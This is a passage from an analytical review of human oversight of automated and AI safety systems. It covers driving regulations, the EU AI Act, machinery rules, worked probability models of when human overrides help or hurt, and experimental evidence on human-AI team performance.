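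These practices weaken the claim that safety concepts in general overestimate people. Engineers in process and nuclear safety decided long ago that people were a poor choice for certain urgent tasks, and they expressed that decision in numbers. They decided this task by task, and they kept people for diagnosis, repair and work in the hours afterward, when a delay of some minutes does less harm.

### People as the yardstick

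Some standards and laws use human performance to define how well a machine must perform. UN Regulation No. 157 sets fixed requirements for some situations, such as that a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing in front of it. In conditions these requirements do not cover, the system must minimise risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. This standard is higher than average human driving because it excludes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

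The regulation's Annex 3 describes two mathematical models of a driver for this comparison. Regulators can simulate them in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated car has to avoid it too.

In a cut-in, the driver in the first model starts to perceive a risk when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, which is a hard stop on a dry road. The driver in the second model anticipates more, reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first and at no more than 6 metres per second squared.

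Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour when a car doing 40 starts to move into its lane. The gap closes at 5.6 metres per second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the first model begins to brake and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match, so the model needs a gap of about ten metres when it first perceives the risk. If the gap is seven metres, the model crashes, and the regulation's method classes the crash as unpreventable. A machine with the same brakes that began to brake after 0.3 seconds would need about 5.3 metres, so it would avoid the crash.

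Annex 3 of the regulation states that an automated system may prevent some crashes that count as "unpreventable" by human standards, and paragraph 5.1.1 requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. The human driver is therefore supposed to be a minimum standard. But Annex 4 defines unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual car. A manufacturer whose system only equals that driver can argue that its risk is reasonable, even if a rival's system would have prevented more crashes. The definition does not raise the minimum as machines improve, so once they routinely outperform the model driver, passing the test will be little help in telling which of them is safer.

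The benchmark also has to be accurate, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, note that the regulation gives no sources for the first model's values. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads for two years. In each near-crash, a slower car cut in and the driver avoided a collision by braking. The researchers replaced the driver's reaction with each model's and kept the other car on its original path.

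The first model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second generally braked much earlier, possibly because it reacted to small sideways movements. On this evidence, the first model is too lenient a standard for cut-ins, and a regulator who relied on it could excuse crashes that ordinary drivers avoid. The second is stricter, but seems more cautious than competent drivers are.

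Studying near-crashes favored the drivers in the comparison with the models, since by definition they had avoided crashing, but only to a limited extent, because just three of the 685 events that the researchers began with were crashes. Other limits matter more. The sample was small, all the drivers had been paying attention, and the study left out cases in which they steered away, since neither model can steer. The study is good evidence about braking for cars that cut in, but under the regulation the models must also work in two other situations.

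A later set of rules keeps the human comparison but drops the idea of one official driver. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, and UN News (2026) reported that these systems must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Manufacturers will also have to get their safety management audited and monitor how their vehicles perform on the road. The rules are not yet in force as a UN regulation. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

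*ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, describes how the drafters want to interpret the comparison with a competent and careful driver. It treats this driver as a "general concept", and each manufacturer explains how it has applied the concept. A manufacturer may compare its system with a reference driver or examine the system's behaviour directly, and no approach counts as better in advance. This avoids tying every approval to a doubtful model, but it makes approvals harder to compare, since two companies could both claim to match a competent driver and mean different things.

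### Who has the last word

The introduction to UN Regulation No. 157 states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed requirements limit this. A driver who brakes harder than the system must be able to override it. Pressing the accelerator may also override the system, but not if this would make it break the regulation's other requirements. Paragraph 6.3.6 allows the system to weaken or ignore a driver's input on any control if that input is about to cause a collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay deactivating until the danger has passed.

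Under this regulation, the driver in the earlier example might therefore fail to override automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. The clauses give priority to braking, much as a light curtain gives priority to stopping the arm, because braking is usually safer.

Drafters are considering a further step for the new UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request of 1 October 2026 from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation. For one class of systems, these parties want the car to assess a user who asks to take over, and to begin handing over control only if it can establish that the user is available to drive.

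Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

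These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed fields such as employment and emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. An amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

An AI system that ranks emergency calls might identify the most urgent one more often than the dispatcher who oversees it. Article 14 requires that the dispatcher be able to reverse the ranking. It does not require that the dispatcher be better than the system, or that the two together produce better rankings than the system alone. It mentions the risk of trusting the system too much but not the risk of rejecting good advice, which can also lead to deaths if an ambulance goes to the wrong address first. The word "effectively" could be read to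 exclude oversight by a person who regularly makes the result worse, but the article does not define the word or set a test for it.

The rule aims to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Someone wrongly refused a job may need a person who can reverse the decision, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than people overall. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check helps only if the two people do not make the same mistakes.

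The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and is more specific about what a human supervisor does. Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless tractor, to have a supervisory function that gives a person at a distance a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and warns them of danger. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. The function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, so a tractor's supervisor can use it to halt the tractor when a child walks into the field, but not to plough.

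Someone who drives a tractor less well than the machine does can reasonably do this job, as long as they can recognise danger in time. The regulation requires a warning of situations that need intervention, including unforeseen ones. It does not specify how a machine should warn of something its designers did not foresee, and it does not limit how many tractors one person may watch.

Annex III also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change as they learn. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time to keep them safe. Software that makes safety-related decisions must keep records of those decisions for a year. An outside body, rather than the manufacturer, must assess safety components that use machine learning in this way. The rules do not require whoever corrects the machine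 to understand what it has learned. The limit on task and space is the stronger protection because it works even if nobody understands what the machine has learned.

### Standards for artificial intelligence in safety functions

Machine learning raises a problem that the older functional-safety standards did not address. A deep-learning system is too complex to describe in full, which makes it hard to evaluate. In KAN's article *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, two German occupational-safety specialists noted that IEC 61508 contained no usable guidance on AI. A first report on the subject was in preparation at the time.

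*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, January 2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI that engineers use to develop one, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. At the gearbox bench, AI inside a safety function might be a camera that is trained to recognise hands and stops the arm when it detects one. If AI only plans the arm's movements, an ordinary light curtain can still stop the arm.

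The light curtain is attractive because engineers can calculate how often it will fail without understanding how the AI plans. A simple device can therefore restrain a much more capable one, and nobody has to supervise a machine they cannot follow. But this works only where a simple measurement, such as whether a beam is broken, reveals the danger and stopping removes it. A simple measurement is not enough for a car on a busy street, where the safety system has to tell a child from a bin.

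KAN's specialists criticised the way the draft report graded AI. It ranked uses by how much they could influence a safety function, without considering how dangerous the whole system was. It also sorted technologies by whether they could meet functional-safety standards, even though the report was written because those standards did not cover AI. The criticism is fair, but the report was meant as a first step.

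TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives engineers information but sets no requirements. The first part of a technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to set them, and ISO/IEC registered that part as a project in May 2024. The third part contains examples, and the comment period on a draft of it closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. Carmakers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers how ISO 26262 applies to AI systems in road vehicles (ISO, 2024).

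## Theory: when human authority over a better machine lowers risk

The EU's AI Act has no test for whether a person improves results by reversing a machine's output. Simple probability provides one for decisions with two possible answers, and even a fairly careful person can fail it.

### The override condition

Suppose the camera at the gearbox bench decides whether each gasket is good or bad, and the worker can reverse its decision. Three rates determine the result:

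- e is the share of all gaskets that the machine gets wrong.
- h is the share of the machine's errors that the worker corrects.
- f is the share of the machine's correct decisions that the worker wrongly reverses.

Some of the machine's errors get past the worker, and the worker adds new errors by reversing correct decisions. The error rate of the two together is therefore

joint error = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f.

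The machine alone has an error rate of e, so the worker reduces errors only if

e·h > (1 − e)·f.

The left side is the errors the worker removes, and the right side is the errors the worker adds. The table below follows a worker with h = 0.6 and f = 0.05 through 1,000 gaskets, first with a mediocre machine and then with a good one.

| | e = 0.10 | e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 100 | 10 |
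| Errors the worker misses | 40 | 4 |
| Errors the worker adds | 45 | 49.5 |
| Joint errors | 85 | 53.5 |
| Joint error rate | 0.085 | 0.0535 |

The worker is equally skilled in both columns, but the better machine leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to override by mistake. The break-even error rate is e = f/(h + f) = 0.05/0.65, or about 0.077. At e = 0.01, even a worker who caught every error would make the result worse unless they also cut their false override rate from 5% to about 1%.

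A company could easily miss that the worker is adding errors. When it installs the better machine, joint errors fall from 85 to 53.5, so the managers may conclude that the arrangement works well, even though the machine alone would have made ten.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives the same condition in different notation and reports counts from clinical studies from which the three rates can be calculated. In one study, radiologists read knee scans with advice from a simulated AI system, and in another, clinicians used simulated advice to grade ulcerative colitis. The advice was wrong about 20% of the time in both studies, and the two groups corrected similar shares of the errors (66% and 63%). But the radiologists rejected 20% of the correct advice, and the colitis graders rejected 10%. The radiologists' final error rate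 was 23%, higher than the AI's, and the graders' was 16%, which was lower.

The graders were also more accurate than the AI before they saw its advice, so their results don't show a weaker person improving a stronger machine. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven studies, and in all four where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians' final decisions were worse than the AI's advice. The condition allows for exceptions, but there were none in these studies.

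### What each mistake costs

Counting errors treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the worker has a stop button, and the arm wrongly classifies its path as clear before 1% of its movements. The worker stops 60% of these dangerous movements and 5% of the safe ones. A dangerous movement that nobody stops causes 100 units of harm, and a needless stop causes 1.

Without the worker, the expected loss per movement is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. With the worker, it is 0.004 × 100 for dangerous movements that continue plus 0.0495 × 1 for needless stops, or about 0.45. The worker and machine together make more than five times as many errors as the machine alone, but their expected loss is less than half as large.

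With costs included, oversight helps if

e·h × (cost of a missed error) > (1 − e)·f × (cost of a false override).

The break-even error rate falls from 7.7% to about 0.08%, or one movement in 1,200. The stop button would do more harm than good only if the arm erred less often than that.

A worker who presses the stop button does not need to know how the arm should have moved, or even to be right most of the time. In this example, about nine stops in ten are needless. The button is still worth having because a needless stop wastes a few seconds, while a worker may lose a hand if a danger is missed.

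The argument depends on needless stops doing little harm. If each one did more than about 12 units of harm, the worker would do more harm than good. This could easily happen on a motorway, where a car that stops for no reason may get hit from behind. When a driver presses the accelerator to override automatic braking, a correct override usually saves a little time, but a mistaken one may kill a pedestrian. Someone's judgment can therefore be good enough for a stop button but not for a button that cancels an automatic stop.

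### When the machine should act without permission

The same reasoning applies to a machine that overrides a person. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) examined a common principle in writing on human-centred automation, that "the human must have final authority over the automation". They argued that whether this principle is right depends on the situation, and gave two driving examples. In one, the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver does nothing. In the other, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming from behind.

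In the braking example, the computer first judges whether the traffic situation is dangerous. If it concludes that it is, it checks whether the driver is braking. If it finds no braking, it either warns the driver or applies the brakes, depending on the design. Both judgments can be wrong. Let p be the probability that the computer recognises a real danger, q the probability that it recognises that the driver is not braking, and r the probability that a warned driver responds properly in time. If the two judgments fail independently, the chances of preventing an accident are

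- p·q·r with a warning
- p·q with automatic braking.

Since r cannot be more than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many of these accidents as a warning does, however good or bad the computer is. Inagaki and Sheridan did not assign values to the probabilities, but with invented values of p = 0.95, q = 0.99 and r = 0.7, a warning prevents 66% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%.

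This does not yet show that the car should brake, because the computer will sometimes detect danger where there is none. These false alarms are equally frequent in both designs, but needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning is only annoying. Inagaki and Sheridan recognised this difference but did not weigh it against the accidents prevented.

Suppose the computer checks the road at 100,000 moments when the driver is not braking. A hundred of these are dangerous, and the computer wrongly flags 0.2% of the safe ones. Automatic braking then prevents 28 more accidents than warnings would, and causes about 198 needless emergency stops. It is safer overall if a needless stop does, on average, less than a seventh of the harm of one of those accidents. If only ten of the moments are dangerous, the limit falls to a seventieth, because the computer is just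 as accurate but has fewer accidents to prevent.

Short emergencies also favour automatic action because warnings depend on the driver having time to respond. The computer can reduce its false alarms by waiting for more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time. Waiting does less harm when the car brakes automatically, since the driver doesn't have to react first.

In the lane-change example, the computer first looks for signs that the driver intends to move over, such as frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks the traffic. Inagaki and Sheridan compared a warning with two kinds of intervention. "Soft protection" makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. "Hard protection" ignores the driver's steering for a while. Hard protection prevents the most accidents because the driver cannot reject it, but when the computer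 is wrong, it blocks a safe lane change that the driver may need, for example to swerve around a fallen ladder.

In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, where the computer made no errors, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that forbids what they want to do. The two researchers favour designs, such as soft protection, that let the driver take authority back.

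Authority may also need to change within seconds. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005), Inagaki describes an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should abort if the aircraft has not reached a speed called V1, and continue if it has. In Inagaki's mathematical analysis, the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. Close to V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate because they can't tell whether the engine has failed. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances. The pilot's general ability stays the same, but the time to use it shrinks as the aircraft nears V1.

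Inagaki and Sheridan's model is therefore a good argument against always giving humans authority. It does not show how often machines should take over, because it leaves out how common dangerous situations are and how much harm each mistake does. It also assumes that the computer's two judgments fail independently, but a single software fault could make both wrong.

A more serious gap is that the analysis treats the driver's behavior as fixed. Repeated false warnings might make drivers less likely to respond to real ones, which would lower r. Drivers who trust the automatic brakes might pay less attention, which would create more dangerous moments. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, reports that this second worry, held by Japanese authorities, led to a decision to design emergency braking to soften collisions instead of avoiding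 them.

Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on such a system. They rarely see it work, they gain only a few seconds from relying on it, and they would have no time to step in if it failed. This argument is convincing for the final seconds before a crash, but less so for the hour before, when a driver who expects the car to brake may look at a phone for a little longer.

### Why the errors must differ

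If a machine is more accurate than people, people can improve their results by following it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that it is then unclear why a person should take part, apart from legal and ethical reasons. The harder test is complementarity, in which person and machine together do better than either alone.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show why we can't tell from average accuracy whether this will happen. They divide cases into types and give the person and the machine a loss, or average penalty for mistakes, on each type. The joint loss on each type lies between the two, depending on how much weight the person's judgment gets. Their example is prediction from medical records, with two equally common types of case. The person's average loss is always 0.75 and the machine's is always 0.50.

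| Scenario | Case type | Person's loss | Machine's loss | Weight on person | Joint loss | Average joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 | |
| | B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 2 | A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 | |
| | B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 3 | A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 | |
| | B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Scenarios 1 and 2 differ only in when the person defers to the machine. In scenario 1, the person insists on their own judgment when the machine's is better and defers when their own is better, so the pair does worse than either would alone. In scenario 2, the person mostly avoids these errors, but the pair still does worse than the machine alone. In scenario 3, the person defers exactly as in scenario 2, but the person's and machine's strengths differ more, and the pair does better than the machine alone.

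A weighted combination of person and machine can beat the machine alone only if the person has the lower loss on at least one type. Otherwise, the joint loss on each type can never be lower than the machine's, whatever the weighting. Even when the combination lowers the average loss, as in scenario 3, it can be more dangerous for one group: patients of type B would have done better with the person alone (0.35 instead of 0.46).

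The person also has to know when to defer. In a decision between two options, someone who overrides the machine at every disagreement always ends up with their own answer, so the joint error rate equals that person's own error rate. If the machine is more accurate, the person can reduce errors only by sometimes accepting an answer they disagree with.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the person alone would be wrong in 150. The person would have been right in 30 of the machine's 50 errors, but wrong in 130 of the cases it got right. If the person overrules the machine whenever they disagree, that removes 30 errors and adds 130. If the person overrules it only when they feel sure, and this leaves 20 good reversals and 10 bad ones, the total falls to 40 errors, fewer than either would make alone. This works only if the person's confidence is a good guide to whether they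 are right. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* makes calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, its first requirement for complementarity.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied both requirements in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, using 4,800 distorted photographs. In the study, 145 people and several neural networks sorted the photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, and a statistical model combined their answers in pairs. Confidence scores had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and a similar figure between two networks. On the most distorted images, using the people's confidence ratings raised the accuracy of person–network pairs from 63.6% to 68.6%, even without the networks' confidence scores.

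They also derived an exact condition for a mixed pair to beat both two people and two machines. Let a be a classifier's strength, meaning how clearly its scores separate the right label from the wrong ones, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of a pair. If everyone's scores are equally noisy, the strength r of the best combination follows from

- r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ·a_H·a_M) / (1 − ρ²) for a person and a machine
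- r² = 2a² / (1 + ρ) for two people or two machines.

Suppose a person has strength 1, and errors have a correlation of 0.4 between the person and a machine (a mixed pair) and 0.7 between two machines. If each machine has strength 1.2, the mixed pair scores 1.33 and just beats the two machines, which score 1.30. If each machine has strength 1.5, the mixed pair scores 1.56, which is better than one machine alone but worse than the two machines' 1.63. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that mixed pairs won only when people and machines performed at fairly similar levels, and that this range would widen if their errors were less correlated.

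A safety engineer should therefore compare a human supervisor with other kinds of second check as well as with no check. But the formulas describe the best possible combination, and a statistical model combined the answers. People may do much worse when they combine the answers themselves.

Newer results mostly make the requirements stricter. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that a rule using only each party's overall accuracy generally cannot produce complementarity. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that if errors are correlated above a threshold, no rule for combining answers by confidence lets a team beat its better member. The result does not cover discussion that produces new answers, so a team might still beat its better member if the person questions the machine's reasoning. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under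 Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models do not naturally meet its conditions on forecasting benchmarks, and that prompting them to make different errors from people helped little.

People may also misjudge how much a machine's assessment adds to their own. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and a blood test result multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1. An AI system's assessment of the same result adds no new evidence. If the doctor treats it as independent confirmation and multiplies by four again, the doctor will believe the chance is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, when it is still 50%.

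*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mistake under the name correlation neglect. In the model, AI advice helps if the value of its new information exceeds the harm from using it badly. When the person and the AI share little information, even weak AI helps. When they share a moderate amount, weak AI makes people perform worse and stronger AI makes them perform better. When they share a great deal, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the machine alone as the AI improves. In all three cases, the machine alone eventually does best, provided that it keeps improving, people do not get better at using it, and they make this particular mistake.

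Campagner and colleagues blame a "dominance trap", in which strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in their data, the clinicians seem to have overridden the AI too readily. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate, clinicians who had been right when it was wrong kept their answer about 85% to 91% of the time. Those who had been wrong when it was right also kept their answer, 59% to 84% of the time. Designing the system to encourage more overrides could make this second error more common.

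### How much the person contributes

A person may have the last word and still have little influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that influence. They start from entropy, written H, which is a measure of uncertainty. An action as unpredictable as a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an action that is certain has an entropy of zero. If Z is the final action and Y is everything that the machine sensed, concluded and chose, the person's share of responsibility is

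H(Z given Y) / H(Z).

The operator's share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's part is known. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the operator ignores the machine and knowing its part does not reduce the uncertainty, the share is 1.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final decision. They assume the operator is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the machine is. If the machine tells targets from non-targets more than twice as well as the operator, by a standard measure of sensitivity, the operator's share falls below 20%. If the machine is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. These results are the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or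 can only veto it, because a rational operator makes the same decisions either way.

They conclude that requiring a human "in the loop" can be misleading and may expose operators to blame for results they hardly affected. This conclusion concerns causal influence, which is only one consideration in legal responsibility, but it is still a useful warning against treating a signature as control.

The measure does not show whether the person makes the system safer. Suppose the gasket camera answers "good" and "bad" equally often, and the worker is equally likely to reverse either answer. At e = 0.01, a worker with h = 0.6 and f = 0.05 reverses 5.55% of decisions, which gives a share of about 31%. A better worker, who also catches 60% of the errors but never reverses a correct decision, has a share of only about 5%. Yet the first worker makes the result much worse, while the second makes it much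 better. A person with a low share can still be useful, because a good supervisor of a good machine should rarely change anything.

### Unknown and changing rates

All these results assume that the error and detection rates are known, but those rates are hardest to measure when the machine is good. At e = 0.01, a test of 1,000 cases will contain about ten machine errors. If the supervisor catches six of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for h runs from about 26% to 88%. This uncertainty hardly matters for the stop button, because even a worker with h = 0.26 reduces the expected loss from 1.0 to about 0.79. It could change the decision when false overrides do a lot of harm.

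An average error rate can also hide the conditions in which a person is most useful. Suppose a machine is wrong in 20% of cases in fog and 0.5% otherwise, and that 2.5% of cases occur in fog. Its overall error rate is about 0.99%, so the worker from the first example would make the result worse by supervising every case. If the worker supervises only in fog, the overall rate falls to about 0.79%. This requires something to recognise the fog, and it won't help with a problem nobody has anticipated.

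The value of h will not stay fixed either, because a supervisor's skill can fade with disuse, as Bainbridge warned. In the stop-button example, a fall in h from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the expected cost from 0.45 to 0.85. The worker still lowers the risk, but a company that relied on the original figure would be accepting almost twice the risk it expected. Growing trust in the machine can lower f as well, because someone who rarely intervenes also makes few false overrides. If the supervisor never intervenes, h and f are both 0 and the system is exactly as safe as the machine alone.

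Even if the supervisor's skill does not change, h can fall because the machine's remaining errors are different. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the supervisor can recognise 60 of them. Engineers then train it on human-labelled examples, and it stops making 50 of those 60 errors. The supervisor can recognise only ten of the 50 that remain, so h falls from 0.6 to 0.2. With f still at 0.05, joint error rises slightly, from 0.085 to 0.0875, even though the machine's own error rate has halved. Blind spots that people and machines share therefore account for a larger share of the machine's errors as it improves, and using human judgments as the standard of correctness will not reveal them.

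Applying the condition also requires someone to define an error. The earlier braking system, which does not slow down when it cannot tell a child from a bin, might be wrong in 1% of such cases by its designers' standard and 10% by a careful driver's. With h = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the driver's overrides make things worse if the error rate is 1% but help if it is 10%. If the designers score the overrides by their own standard, they will also count some of the driver's best decisions as false overrides.

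Douer and Meyer's model gives some support for relying on people in such a case. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is normally below 10%. It rises to between 40% and 50% if their thresholds for acting are very different, as they would be if the operator and the machine gave very different weights to each kind of mistake. A rational operator relies less on a machine that weights the outcomes differently, even though the machine is more sensitive. But the model assumes that the operator knows about this difference. If engineers train a system to produce outputs that its supervisor approves, some of its errors may look right to the supervisor. Then h would be lowest for those errors, and asking the supervisor to grade more outputs would not uncover them.

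## Experiments comparing people, machines and the two together

Whether a person improves a machine's results depends on error and override rates, which researchers have to measure. The most direct way to do this is to give similar cases to people alone, the machine alone, and people using the machine. If researchers don't test the machine alone, they may find that it helps people but miss that it would have done better on its own.

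### The pooled results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and covered tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. The paper used Hedges' g to combine different kinds of scores. Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

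People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, the combination would score about six points above people alone and two points below the better of the two.

The result depended heavily on who was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both parties (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

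| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from who made the final decision. In more than 95% of the systems, a person did so after seeing the AI's output. Someone who ignored the AI completely would perform just as they did alone, so the combination would match the better of the two when the person was better and fall short by the AI's full lead when the AI was better. The losses can therefore arise from people keeping too many of their own answers, without any unusual failing. The gains are harder to explain this way, since people must have accepted the right advice to achieve them.

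The effect of combining people and machines also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. Combinations showed a loss on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They showed an apparent gain on creation tasks, such as writing a text (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results this could be due to chance. Much safety work consists of decisions, such as whether to brake or whether an alarm is real, so the result for decision tasks is usually the relevant one.

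These experiments are mainly evidence about machines that give advice, roughly level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and much weaker evidence about machines that act by themselves while a person watches. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, as Fitts would have recommended. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the estimate was too uncertain to show a real gain. The analysis also leaves out work that neither people nor AI can do alone.

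Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

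None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so some other feature of the experiments may explain the difference. Feedback is also hard to provide in safety work. A worker who stops the robot arm at the gearbox bench may never find out whether it would have hit anyone. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative ones, such as chatbots. In the preprint *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies, and found the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone in the experiments that allowed this comparison (g = −0.35). Excluding outlying experiments made the shortfall smaller (g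 = −0.20). Only 54 of 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so most cannot show whether people made the AI's results worse.

In the newer studies, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This supports function allocation over having both make the whole decision, but the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Language models also searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 2026 figures are therefore less trustworthy than one would expect from the size of the collection, though their agreement with the earlier, conventional analysis is reassuring.

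### Doctors with language models

Medicine has some of the most detailed trials of this kind. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work with or without GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal reference sources and had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know who had written each answer scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning, including the evidence for and against each possibility and the next steps.

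The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated benefit of access was two percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The estimate of GPT-4's lead over the doctors without it was also imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 30 points, because the researchers ran GPT-4 only three times on six cases.

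Goh and colleagues had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors wrote their own. The researchers suggested that training doctors to write better instructions might help, but their trial provides only weak evidence for this. Doctors who used such models more than once a month seemed to gain five points from access and the others nothing, but the confidence interval for the experienced group ran from −7 to 16 points. The trial did not test training, or any other explanation for why the doctors failed to benefit from a model that did well by itself.

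Radiologists had similar difficulties with an earlier kind of AI. In *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed the data and attributes part of this to "automation neglect", or giving the AI too little weight. The radiologists also showed what Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

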